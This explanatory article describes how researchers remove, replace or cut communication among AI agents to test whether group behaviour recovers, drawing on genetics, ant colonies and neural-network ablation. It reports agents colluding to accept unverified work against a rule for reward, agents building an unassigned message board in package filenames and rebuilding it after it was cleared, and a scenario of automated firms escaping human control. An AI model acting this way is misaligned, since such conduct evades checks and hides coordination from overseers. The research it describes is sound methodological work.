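# Knockout, replacement and communication-ablation experiments on multi-agent AI systems

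## What do these experiments test, and what do they change?

In knockout, replacement and communication-ablation experiments, researchers take a group of AI agents that already works together and remove a member, replace one or cut a line of communication. They then measure whether the group still arrives at the same result. The vocabulary comes from biology, where researchers knock out a single gene to learn what depended on it. Groups of AI agents are becoming common, and in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic expects real-world interactions between agents to increase as they take on more work in shared codebases and markets.

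An agent is an AI model that has its own instructions, memory and tools and can act over many steps. The model is nearly always a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to generate more of it. Agents that affect one another through messages, shared files or a shared environment form a multi-agent system, and any route by which information passes between them is a channel. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual ways of organising such a system. Agents may work alone, with the system returning the first successful attempt, or share findings with all their peers between rounds. They may also answer to an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others and combines their results, with or without extra links among the workers. The experimenter measures a collective outcome, which is a result of the whole group, such as its rate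 of task success or the price level in a market. Researchers have to choose this outcome before the experiment, because a group does many things at once and anyone who searches the record afterwards will find some result that the experiment left unchanged.

A small case from Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* (2026) illustrates most of the difficulties. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each check a piece of code and then vote to accept or reject the other's work. Under the rules, an agent may accept only if it has seen its partner's complete log. But the logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and the channel carries only 200 at a time, so agents can comply only by rejecting. They are also rewarded for correct verdicts, however, and accepting usually earns that reward. New agents reject, but in the pairs Cahyono went on to study, both agents came to accept each other's work based on a summary, though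 neither was told to waive the rule. Cahyono then wiped one agent's memory, in effect replacing it with a new agent under the same name.

With the reward switched off, no pair colluded again, because the newcomer never accepted unverified work. The old partner still accepted it in 73%, 99% or 56% of its verdicts, depending on which of three models it ran on. With the reward left on, mutual acceptance returned, even when the newcomer ran on a different model. One agent's habit therefore persisted after its partner was replaced, but collusion by the pair required either both original agents or a reward that led the newcomer to learn the same behaviour.

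### The hypothesis

The strongest claim that a recovery could support is collective goal pursuit, the hypothesis that the group as a whole steers towards an outcome and changes its means when something obstructs it. Such a group should do more than continue its earlier behaviour when its usual chain of actions is blocked. It should find a compensating route, which is a different chain of actions that restores the outcome. Cahyono's unrewarded pairs did not find a compensating route.

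Good teamwork on an assigned task can look much the same as a group pursuing its own goal. Suppose an orchestrator detects that a worker has stopped responding and gives its job to another. The group has reached its goal by a different route, but a user set that goal, and the orchestrator's instructions may well have covered reassigning the work. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates the two cases by research question. Where agents have roles and protocols, researchers ask how well the team performs, and where agents meet in an open-ended environment, researchers ask what structure emerges from their interactions. Recovery in a team with assigned roles is useful engineering but weak evidence that the group has a goal of its own.

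The other extreme is a mere aggregate of individual acts. A system in which agents work alone and the first success is returned is an aggregate by construction, yet it would often perform just as well after losing a member, since another attempt may succeed anyway. Robustness alone therefore cannot distinguish a collective from an aggregate. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used a more specific test. Groups of ten agents each proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not talk or see one another's guesses, and they learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. If all of them correct in the same direction, the total swings back and forth, so success requires complementary behaviour. Riedl tested whether the agents' guesses taken together carried information about the group's next state that no single agent's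 guess did. Groups with plain instructions showed such joint structure over time but little alignment between agents. When Riedl gave the agents personas and told them to think about what others might do, the members developed stable differences that complemented each other in working toward the target. That is good evidence of an integrated group, although Riedl chose the target.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, offer a criterion for when a group counts as an agent: treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed must successfully predict what it does. The prediction has to hold when someone interferes. In simplified notation,

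$$P(\tau(V)\mid \text{do } y) = P^{*}(V^{*}\mid \text{do } \omega(y))$$

Here $V$ stands for what the individual members do, $\tau$ summarises it at the level of the group, and $y$ is a change to how the members decide. The function $\omega$ maps that change to a change in the group-level model, whose variables are $V^{*}$. The equation requires that changing the members and then summarising gives the same distribution of results as changing the imagined group agent directly.

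Jørgensen and colleagues tried this on simulated countries whose citizens vote on pollution levels. Under median voting, a model that treated each country as a single agent predicted the effect of changes in citizens' preferences with 89% less error than a baseline that assumed no effect. When a randomly drawn citizen decided for the whole country, the single-agent model did 9% worse than the baseline. They also point out that anything counts as a rational agent if its supposed goal is equally satisfied by every outcome, but such a goal can't be used to predict anything. A claim that a group pursues a goal therefore has to include a prediction of what the group would do if the goal were blocked.

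### Where the test comes from

Andrew Critch's 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* contains a well-known informal version of the idea of testing a group process by interfering with its members. The post discusses how AI might lead to human extinction without any single system being the cause, and uses the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler takes steps to catch up. Critch calls this robustness. The person in front may also change several times on the way, with whoever is there doing more of the navigating. Critch calls this agent-agnosticism, meaning that the process needs leaders and followers but it matters fairly little who fills these roles.

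Critch's larger example is an economy of automated companies that gradually escapes human control. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another, but both end the same way because competitive pressure to produce favours companies that automate faster. Critch expects a robust process of this kind to have a control loop behind it, meaning feedback that keeps the process on course and doesn't have to be located within any one participant.

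Critch offers an informal definition, with two conditions, for readers who want to call the process itself an agent. The process's boundary must cut across the boundaries of the "host" agents it runs on, and the process must tend to keep functioning when someone interferes with it at the level of one host. Critch advises against calling such processes agents, however, saying it would "introduce more confusion than it's worth". It is still disputed whether a process that meets both conditions has a goal.

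The restaurant example gives some reason for the caution, because every walker in it presumably wants dinner. The group persists because each member separately holds that intention, and a straggler's own appetite is enough to explain why they return. Agents running on one model with similar instructions are in much the same position. Critch's second condition is also quite easy to meet. It concerns interference with a single host, so any group with a spare member may meet it.

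In a comment under the post, Thomas Krendl Gilbert, whom Critch credits with input on the concept, wrote that roles such as producer and consumer explain the major decisions in an agent-agnostic process better than particular agents do. This claim can be tested, because if it is true, putting a new agent into a role should matter less than leaving the role empty.

### The operations

Critch proposed no experiments on AI agents. Cahyono's interventions grew out of research on price collusion between algorithms, and Lu and colleagues' interventions grew out of cooperative game theory. The operations below are sorted by what the experimenter changes.

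| Operation | What the experimenter does | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout | Removes an agent and leaves its place empty | Does the outcome need that place to have anyone in it? |
| Replacement | Puts another agent in the removed agent's place, usually without its memory | Does the outcome need that particular member, or only someone in the role? |
| Model swap | Changes the underlying AI model of one or all agents and keeps roles, instructions and tools | Does the outcome rest on the habits of one model? |
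| Communication ablation | Cuts, blanks or scrambles a channel | Does the outcome need the information that passes through it? |
| Turnover | Replaces members one after another until few or none of the original ones remain | Can the outcome outlast everyone who started it? |

A model swap is a replacement that changes only the model filling a seat. In practice, its effects differ greatly from those of a knockout. Lu and colleagues applied both to the same teams on PlanCraft, a set of planning tasks in the game Minecraft, and measured how evenly the effects were spread over the members, from 0 (one agent accounts for everything) to 1 (all count equally). In teams with an orchestrator, the score was 0.58 for knockouts and 0.93 for model swaps. Knockouts had the largest effects at the few seats that the system could not run without, above all the orchestrator's, whereas no seat stood out as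 strongly under model swaps. An agent's "importance" therefore depends on which operation is used, which fits Gilbert's emphasis on roles.

In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) put seven working models into a group chat with an eighth that returned only error notices because its host had withdrawn it from service. In 6 of 21 baseline runs, other agents remarked on the absence, and in a few cases they took over the missing agent's tasks or shared them out. This was not a knockout, because the eighth agent had never worked and the group had no earlier performance to restore. El Kandoussi also coded what the agents wrote but did not score the quality of their plans.

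If an experimenter replaces a member by wiping its memory but keeps its instructions, the new member may still behave much like the old one. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran a social world of fifty agents, each with a fixed persona prompt and a memory that it wrote for itself. Moving either the prompt or the memory from a donor to a recipient shifted the recipient's behaviour about 60% of the way towards the donor's, and memory had a slightly larger effect. Replacing everyone at once also differs from turnover, in which some old members remain at each step until the last one leaves. When Cahyono wiped both agents' memories, collusion stopped in every pair, but neither newcomer had an experienced partner to learn from.

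### Why watching is not enough

Studying the logs of an undisturbed group takes fewer resources than experimenting on it, but the logs can look the same whether the agents agree because they share a goal or because they share a habit. As Jørgensen and colleagues stress, a goal is revealed by what an agent would have done in different circumstances, and the logs record only the circumstances the group happened to meet.

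In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had twelve agents play a cooperation game in which each decides how much to pay into a common pot. They note that high contributions may come from imitation, from shared expectations about what one ought to pay, or from a calculation that generosity earns better treatment, and that behaviour alone does not show which. They therefore asked each agent privately what it expected, removed parts of the social set-up in turn, and exposed the groups to an adversarial disruption. Expectations recovered faster than contributions after the disruption, a difference that contributions in an undisturbed group could not have shown.

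Predicting the effect of removing agents is not a reliable substitute for removing them. Lu and colleagues had AI judges estimate how a team would perform without given members, then actually removed those members. On PlanCraft, the judges were wrong in 30–52% of cases, mostly because they predicted success where the reduced team failed. A stronger judge was not reliably more accurate.

Deleting agents from the data after the fact cannot show how the remaining agents would have behaved if the deleted ones had never been there. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) analyses records from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where interactions among several parties at once had largely collapsed. Removing the 66.1% of agents flagged as coordinated bots made the measured collapse worse. The paper acknowledges that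 the bots may have been degrading an otherwise cohesive structure, or may have been the main source of what group interaction there was.

Some disturbances happen by accident. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents, during a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, used filenames in a compromised package manager as a message board, which nobody had assigned them to do. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. This looks like a communication ablation followed by a recovery, but there was no comparison group of agents working under the same conditions without the shared history. Such agents might also have started a message board when they got stuck on the same task. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the group was defending its channel or individual agents had solved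 the same problem twice.

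## How must an experiment be built for a recovery to mean something?

If removing an agent leaves the outcome unchanged, it is often a mistake to conclude that the agent was doing nothing, because another agent may have taken over its work. Geneticists met this problem long before anyone built groups of AI agents, and researchers who study ant colonies and the internal workings of language models have met it too. Their controls carry over to agents with little change.

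### When a backup stands ready

A knockout applies the "but for" test that courts use in injury cases. In the usual wording, given in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), an act is a cause of an injury if and only if the injury would not have occurred but for the act. If a team still delivers its code after losing an agent, that agent fails the test and seems not to have been a cause of the delivery.

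A standard example from philosophy shows how the test goes wrong. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the test even though it broke the bottle. Philosophers call this preemption, because one potential cause acts first and keeps another from acting. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) distinguishes it from overdetermination, where several sufficient causes operate together, as when two fatal shots strike at once. Both can happen among agents. If an orchestrator takes the first working answer from two equally able workers, the faster worker preempts the slower one. If two reviewers report the same fault and either report would have been enough for rejection, the rejection is overdetermined.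 In both cases, removing one worker or one reviewer doesn't change the outcome.

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, repaired the test by writing such stories as variables linked by equations. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) uses $ST$ and $BT$ for whether Suzy and Billy throw, and $SH$ and $BH$ for whether each one's rock hits the intact bottle. With $BS$ for whether the bottle shatters, the story becomes

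$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = BT \text{ and not } SH, \qquad BS = SH \text{ or } BH$$

Both children threw, but only Suzy's rock hit the bottle, so $SH$ is 1 and $BH$ is 0. If we change only $ST$ to 0, $BH$ becomes 1 and the bottle still breaks. The original definition lets us also suppose that Billy does not throw, in which case the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. $BH$ was 0, so we can keep it there while supposing that Suzy does not throw. The bottle then survives, so Suzy's throw counts as a cause.

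The first definition corresponds to a double knockout, in which the experimenter removes both the first agent and its backup. The second corresponds to removing only the first agent and making the backup repeat what it did before the removal. Geneticists mostly use double knockouts, and researchers who study neural networks use both methods.

### Compensation in genetics

A yeast cell needs only about 20% of its roughly 6,000 genes to survive under standard laboratory conditions, according to *TheCellMap.org* (Usaj, Tan and colleagues, 2017). The other genes do not necessarily have backups. *Fault Tolerance in Protein Interaction Networks* points out that a gene may produce an enzyme for using one particular nutrient, and the cell can do without that enzyme while it has other nutrients. Similarly, a team may seem not to need its security reviewer because none of the test tasks contained a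 security flaw.

A double knockout helps to separate a gene with a backup from a gene with nothing to do. Researchers delete gene A, gene B and then both, and measure how well each strain grows relative to normal yeast. Usaj and colleagues describe the usual way of working out what to expect, which is to multiply the two single results. The interaction between the genes is the departure from that product:

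$$\varepsilon = w_{AB} - w_A\, w_B$$

If one deletion leaves growth at 0.9 and the other at 0.8, the double mutant should grow at 0.72. Growth of only 0.3 would be a strong negative interaction and would suggest that each gene could compensate for the loss of the other. The extreme case is synthetic lethality, in which cells survive either loss but die from both. A screen of about 23 million double mutants found roughly 550,000 negative interactions and 350,000 positive ones, in which the double mutant grows better than expected. Most positive interactions connect genes that are not closely related in function. But genes for parts of the same non-essential protein complex also often interact positively, because once one part is missing, losing another does no further harm. Removing a writer agent and an editor agent that work in sequence would probably show the same pattern.

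Single knockouts miss a great deal in human cells too. *Multiplex enCas12a screens detect functional buffering among paralogs* (Dede, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2020) found that half of all constantly active genes never showed up as important in single-knockout screens of cancer cell lines. Genes with a near-duplicate elsewhere in the genome were overrepresented among them, so the team knocked out about 400 such pairs together.

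However, a negative interaction can appear even if no agent changes its behaviour. Suppose three agents work separately, each with a 50% chance of solving a task, and the task counts as solved if any of them succeeds. The group solves 87.5% of tasks with three members, 75% with two and 50% with one. Removing one agent leaves 86% of the original performance, so the multiplication rule predicts that removing two will leave 73%, but it leaves only 57%. The double knockout detects spare capacity, even though the remaining agent works just as it did before.

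To find out whether something responded to the loss, geneticists have to look for the response itself. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) reviews a well-known case involving the zebrafish gene *egfl7*. When researchers suppressed the gene's product with a chemical reagent, the fish developed severe blood vessel defects, but when they mutated the gene itself, most fish had no obvious defects. Either the reagent was poisonous or the mutants had compensated. The researchers therefore injected the reagent into the mutants, which had no working gene left for it to suppress. These fish had minor defects or none, so poisoning could not explain the difference. The mutants, unlike the fish treated only with the reagent, also produced more of certain related proteins, the Emilins, which likely compensated for the lost gene.

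The timing of the removal also matters. Mice that lack the gene *Pkm2* from the start are viable and fertile, but cultured embryonic cells stop dividing when the gene is deleted later. El-Brolosy and Stainier consider one possible explanation, that a developing organism builds a compensating network around the missing gene, although interactions between cells may account for some such differences. A group of agents that never had a particular member may likewise have organised itself differently, so it cannot show what happens when a group loses that member.

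### Ant colonies

In many insect colonies, more than half the workers are doing nothing at any moment. A popular explanation is that they are a reserve, and Charbonneau, Sasaki and Dornhaus (2017), in *Who needs 'lazy' workers?*, tested it by removing workers. They collected 20 colonies of the ant *Temnothorax rugatulus*, with 1,307 workers, and painted the ants to tell them apart. They filmed every colony for five minutes on each of three consecutive days and noted what each ant was doing every second. Then they removed a fifth of the workers. Five colonies lost their most active ants, nine lost their most inactive and six lost ants chosen at random. They filmed the colonies again one and two weeks later.

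They also calculated what would happen if the remaining ants carried on as before. The active ants they removed had spent 42% of their time on tasks such as foraging and brood care, compared with a colony average of 18%, so the average should have dropped noticeably. A week later it had not dropped significantly. From the paint marks, they could tell that the busiest fifth, mainly nurses and foragers before the removal, consisted two weeks afterwards mainly of ants that had previously been idle or wandering. Colonies that lost their idlest workers did not replace them, and inactivity was still lower after two weeks.

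This contrast is the most useful part of the design. Which ants are busiest may vary by chance from week to week, so if the experimenter removes them, others will soon be the busiest anyway. Charbonneau and colleagues reply that such chance variation should have replaced the idle ants too. Their argument is reasonable but doesn't fully rule out chance. An ant's activity before the removal did not predict its activity two weeks later in any of the treatments, and some formerly idle ants joined the busiest fifth even after random removals, though fewer did. The key treatment also had only five colonies, so the lack of a significant drop is weak evidence that activity fully recovered.

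The conclusion also depends on which outcome is measured. Charbonneau and colleagues measured the average working time per ant. If a colony has a fifth fewer workers and the average is unchanged, it does about a fifth less work in total. This could count as a full recovery by the average or a failure to recover by the total, so the experimenter has to choose between them in advance. The finding also may not extend to other species. *Randomness as a driver of inactivity in social groups* cites experiments on bumble bees in which the idle workers stayed idle and those already active worked harder.

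### Neural networks

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, which the model uses to score every possible next word. Researchers often remove a layer to see what it contributes. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) did this in a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer, which moves information between words, with its output on a different prompt.

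A layer's direct effect is its own contribution to the score of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is the change in that score when the layer is removed and later layers are free to respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because later layers lose an input they depend on. Another attention layer further along increased its contribution, and some late layers that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses restored about 70% of the lost score, so a layer that contributed 10 points would seem to contribute only about 3 if judged by removal alone.

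McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads, and warned against treating a component as unimportant just because removing it does little. Earlier researchers had suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it. No one attributes a goal to the later layers, so a system can restore most of an outcome without anything we would ordinarily call one.

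Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that part of self-repair is an arithmetic effect of a rescaling step called LayerNorm. Removing a component can change the scale of the running total, and LayerNorm then amplifies what is left. In one small model, they removed a component from the last attention layer, where only LayerNorm could have made up for the loss. Scores for groups of agents can mislead in a similar way. If the score is an average over the remaining agents, removing a weak agent raises it even if the others don't change.

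In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the neural equivalent of a double knockout on GPT-2 small, an old and well-studied model. They used sentences in which John gives a drink to somebody and the right completion is Mary. Three attention heads, small units inside the attention layers, normally supply the name. Removing all three lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group alone.

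Gong and colleagues then ran what amounts to Halpern's test. They removed the three primary heads and froze the backups at the output they gave when those heads were present. The lead fell by a further 0.57, which shows that the backups' response to the loss had been keeping it higher. They also checked whether any removal of similar size would have brought out the same backups. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the real set in the damage and the change in output their removal caused, and in their depth in the network. With the real set removed, their method ranked a true backup above some other head about 94% of the time. With the matched sets removed, it did so about 40% of the time, which is no better than guessing, so the backups were responding to the loss of those particular heads.

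They also proved that measuring parts only one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant part. The same problem arises with an idle agent, whose logs may look the same whether or not it would step in after a failure.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups wake up at all. They argue that many apparent backups are counterweights, which oppose the main component all the time and ease off when it goes quiet. A deletion can't separate these two accounts because it gives only one altered point. They therefore weakened the main signal by degrees in four models that were judging statements true or false. On their scale, $\lambda = 1$ is the normal signal, 0 carries no information about the answer and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. They fitted the contribution of each later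 component $r$ with a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the part that does not depend on the main signal. A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the component contributes more as the main signal weakens. The contribution of a backup that switches on would stay flat until the signal fell to some level, and then rise. Of 81 components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the response at intermediate strengths with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit as well, and make no claim outside the range from −1 to 1.

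On GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach behaved as counterweights. Gong and colleagues' results do not rule out the same behavior in their backup heads. Those heads responded more strongly as more primary heads were removed, which also fits a proportional response, and they were already contributing something before the removal. The freezing result still stands, because it shows that the change in the later heads restored the outcome, whether or not those heads had been dormant.

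A group of agents could also contain a counterweight. Suppose a cautious agent always argues against the boldest proposal. When the boldest agent leaves, the cautious agent objects less, so the group's average position hardly moves even though no other agent has taken over the missing role. An experimenter can look for this by weakening a channel in stages, for example by deleting a quarter, then half, then all of an agent's messages.

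### The design step by step

Before running anything, the experimenter writes down the collective outcome to measure, the agent or channel to alter, and the level the outcome must reach, and by when, to count as recovery. An experimenter who chooses the target from the same runs used to test it risks the problem in the ant study, where some of the busiest workers may have been busy only that week. Gong and colleagues avoided this by choosing their matched sets on one group of prompts and testing them on another. Experimenters working with agents could avoid it by choosing the target in separate pilot runs.

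The group then runs until the behaviour has formed, according to a rule that is also fixed in advance. Cahyono, for instance, counted collusion as formed at the second episode in which both agents accepted each other's work. At that point the experimenter saves a history, which must include everything that could carry the behaviour forward, such as each agent's memory, the shared files, any undelivered messages and the state of the environment. Several versions of the run then resume from that history, each with one thing changed.

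| Version | Starts from | What the experimenter does | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Saved history | Resumes the run without a change | Where the outcome would have gone anyway |
| Sham | Saved history | Interrupts the group in the same way but removes nothing it needs | Whether the disturbance alone has an effect |
| Altered | Saved history | Removes or changes the target | Whether the outcome holds, falls or returns |
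| New route cut | Saved history | Leaves the target alone and blocks the suspected compensating route | Whether that route already mattered |
| Both cut | Saved history | Alters the target and blocks the suspected route | Whether the recovery depends on that route |
| Fresh | No shared history | Runs a new group under the same conditions as the altered one | Whether the behaviour would form again by itself |

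An untouched copy of the group, resumed from the same saved history, is a better comparison than the group's own past. Histories saved at the first sign of strong cooperation tend to come from groups at a lucky moment, and many of those groups will slip back even if nobody interferes. Resuming the untouched copy several times also shows how much results vary by chance, since language models usually choose their words partly at random.

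A sham change should resemble the real one in everything except the loss. *Comprehensive interrogation of synthetic lethality in the DNA damage response* gives a thorough example from genetics. The researchers lowered the activity of 548 DNA-repair genes two at a time, covering nearly 150,000 pairs. They used short guide molecules to direct a gene-suppressing tool to each gene, and they also paired each guide with 15 guides that had no target. In another 225 pairs, neither guide had a target. They chose a tool that does not cut DNA, because cuts damage it and could have activated the repair system they wanted to study.

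The equivalent mistake with agents would be to block a channel with a conspicuous error message. The agents might look for another channel because they saw that something was broken, rather than because they lacked the information. In the sham version, the experimenter could show the same error message and still deliver the content. For a knockout, the sham might be to pause the run and reload the same agent with its memory intact. Another useful control is to remove a different agent that was just as active but had no part in the suspected chain of actions, as Gong and colleagues did with their matched heads.

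A fresh group needs the same number of agents as the altered group, with the same models, instructions, tools, incentives and amount of time. It also needs a clean environment. If the old group left notes in a shared folder, newcomers can read them and continue where that group stopped, even if every agent's memory has been wiped. To test whether the folder carries the behaviour, an experimenter can run one fresh group with it and one without.

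If the outcome recovers, the experimenter next traces how, by comparing the logs of the altered and untouched versions for actions that became more common after the change and checking that they came before the recovery. Charbonneau and colleagues could do something like this because they had painted their ants, which let them track individuals. With AI agents, a time-stamped record of every message, file change and tool call serves the same purpose. An agent's own explanation of what it did can suggest what to check, but it does not show that the action mattered.

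The experimenter then blocks the suspected route, which gives the four conditions of a double knockout: untouched, target altered, route blocked, and both. If blocking the route does little while the target is intact but ends the recovery once the target is altered, the route was probably compensating. Freezing is a sharper version of this test, in which the suspected agent keeps working but the experimenter replaces its messages to the others with those it sent in the untouched run. This works best over a few steps, because the replayed messages soon stop making sense as the conversation diverges from the original.

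Any group will fail if enough of its connections are cut, so blocking the route needs its own comparison. The experimenter can block an equally busy channel that the recovery did not use, or check whether the group can still do an unrelated task with the route blocked, much as Gong and colleagues checked that removing their selected heads had little effect on the model's handling of unrelated text. If the group finds another route, the experimenter may want to block that one too, but should decide beforehand how many rounds to run, because it is tempting to stop when the result looks most interesting.

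### Runs, not agents, as the unit

Agents in the same run influence one another and may all drift in the same direction because of an early event, so a run with 700 agents does not provide 700 independent observations. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, measured how strong this effect can be. Agents took turns to pick four songs from a list of 48, read the lyrics and recommend any they liked. In some runs, they could see how many recommendations each song already had. For each of 13 models, the researchers carried out eight separate runs of 720 agents with visible counts and songs sorted by popularity.

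These worlds started from identical conditions and ended with different winners. For all 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who could not see the counts did. When agents judged the songs independently, separate groups of the same size produced nearly identical popularity rankings. If an experimenter had altered one world where agents saw the counts and left another alone, the songs would probably have ended up with different shares even if the alteration had no effect.

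A standard formula shows how little the extra agents may add. With $k$ runs of $n$ agents each, and a correlation of $\rho$ between agents in the same run, the effective number of independent observations is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{kn}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Eight runs of 720 agents contain 5,760 agents. If the correlation between agents in the same run is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 79 independent observations, and this number falls towards eight as the correlation approaches 1. Adding runs is therefore usually more useful than adding agents to each run.

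Saved histories make each run more informative because the experimenter can subtract the untouched result from the altered result within each history, then average the differences. Resuming one history twenty times gives a precise answer about that history, but it still counts as one history. An exact sign test counts only how many histories moved in each direction. If five histories all move the same way, the two-sided p-value is 0.0625, so even a unanimous result needs at least six histories to pass the usual threshold of 0.05.

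### A recovery index

A simple index can combine the altered, untouched and fresh groups. It is an illustration rather than an established measure. Let $A$, $U$ and $F$ be the average outcomes of the altered, untouched and fresh groups at the same time after the change. Then

$$R = \frac{A - F}{U - F}$$

The denominator is the advantage that the untouched group's history gives it over a fresh group, which starts from nothing. The numerator is how much of that advantage the altered group still has. If altered groups cooperate in 66% of rounds, fresh groups in 10% and untouched groups in 80%, the index is (0.66 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.8, so the altered groups have kept 80% of the advantage.

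Now suppose that fresh groups also cooperate in 66% of rounds. The altered groups have done as well as before, but the index is 0 / 0.14 = 0. The behaviour has only formed anew, as it would in a new group, perhaps because the task rewards it or because the model tends that way from the start. Without the fresh groups, the experimenter would have reported 66% in both cases and might have called both a recovery.

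The index depends on when one calculates it. Fresh groups might cooperate in 10% of rounds early on and in 66% later. An index that started at 0.8 would then fall to zero even if the altered groups did not change. Calculating the index straight after the intervention as well helps show whether the altered groups recovered. If they fall to 30% and then climb to 66% while fresh groups stay at 10%, the index rises from about 0.29 to 0.8, and there is a recovery to explain. If they stay at 66% throughout, the index is 0.8 both times, and they had much less to recover from.

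The index becomes unreliable when the fresh and untouched groups have similar averages. If fresh groups average 0.76 and untouched groups 0.80, a shift in the altered groups from 0.77 to 0.79 moves the index from 0.25 to 0.75. The experimenter should therefore report all three averages with the index and estimate its uncertainty by resampling whole histories. When the two comparison groups have equal averages, the index is undefined. This happened in Cahyono's pilot with a simulated auction, where sellers with wiped memories read the public record of past trades and asked the same price as before. The altered, untouched and wiped groups all traded at one price, so the pilot could not show whether anything had persisted.

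## What happens when an agent is removed?

Most published removal experiments on AI agents are simpler than the design just described. Researchers leave one agent out from the start, run the team on a set of tasks and compare its success rate with the full team's. This measures the immediate loss and shows which kinds of agent a team can do without, but it provides little evidence of how a team would reorganise after losing an agent it had worked with.

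Lu and colleagues ran the most thorough of these experiments. They built teams for PlanCraft, WorkBench (office tasks such as scheduling meetings), BrowseComp-Plus (research questions about a fixed library of some 100,000 documents) and LiveCodeBench (competitive programming problems). Each team had four or five workers with different roles, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The workers acted alone (the independent layout), shared findings as peers (decentralised), answered to an orchestrator (centralised), or shared findings and also answered to an orchestrator (hybrid).

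Lu and colleagues then used four methods: removing an agent, asking an AI judge to imagine its removal, replacing its model with the open model GPT-OSS-120B, and having an automatic optimiser rewrite its instructions.

### How to score one agent's contribution

In slightly simplified notation, the score of agent $a_i$ under a given kind of change is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} w_i(S)\,\bigl[\nu(S \cup \{a_i\}) - \nu(S)\bigr]$$

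Here $S$ is a set of other agents that the experimenter has already changed, and $\nu(S)$ is the team's average success with those changes. The bracketed term is the effect of also changing $a_i$, and the weights $w_i(S)$ set how much each $S$ counts. A negative score means the change lowered the team's success. If the change is a removal, the agent's contribution is the negative of this score.

Leave-one-out measures an agent's effect only on the intact team. The experimenter changes one agent, leaves the others alone and records the difference. When the change is a removal, this is an ordinary single knockout. The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, measures the effect of removing an agent from every possible team that includes it. It is the average drop in success when $a_i$ is removed, taken over all the orders in which the agents could be removed one by one. For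 a team of five, leave-one-out requires six measurements and Shapley values require up to 32.

Leave-one-out and Shapley values give different results when an agent has a backup. Suppose agents A and B are interchangeable and either can finish the task alone. If only one is removed, the other finishes the task, so leave-one-out gives each a contribution of 0, even though the team fails when both are removed. The Shapley value averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could be removed. In half the orders, A is removed before B and the team still succeeds. In the other half, A is removed after B and the team fails. A's average contribution is therefore 1/2, and so is B's.

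A Shapley value of 1/2 is ambiguous by itself, however, because quite different pairs produce it:

| Team of two | Success with one agent | Success with both | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent suffices | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Each can do half the tasks | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The task needs both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Two of the five workers in the WorkBench teams closely resembled the pair in the first row. They had the same role and the same tools, for customer records and email, and adding the second brought no further gain. When no orchestrator divided the work among the team's members, the two methods ranked them quite differently. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.50 in the independent layout and only 0.10 in the decentralised one. Across all benchmarks and layouts, it averaged 0.82 for removals.

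Leave-one-out takes little compute and is good for finding an agent that the team can't do without. Like any single knockout, though, it is poor at finding agents that can replace each other. Shapley values are better for this because they include double knockouts, but double knockouts still can't show whether one such agent responded to the loss of the other.

### Importance depends on the change and the outcome

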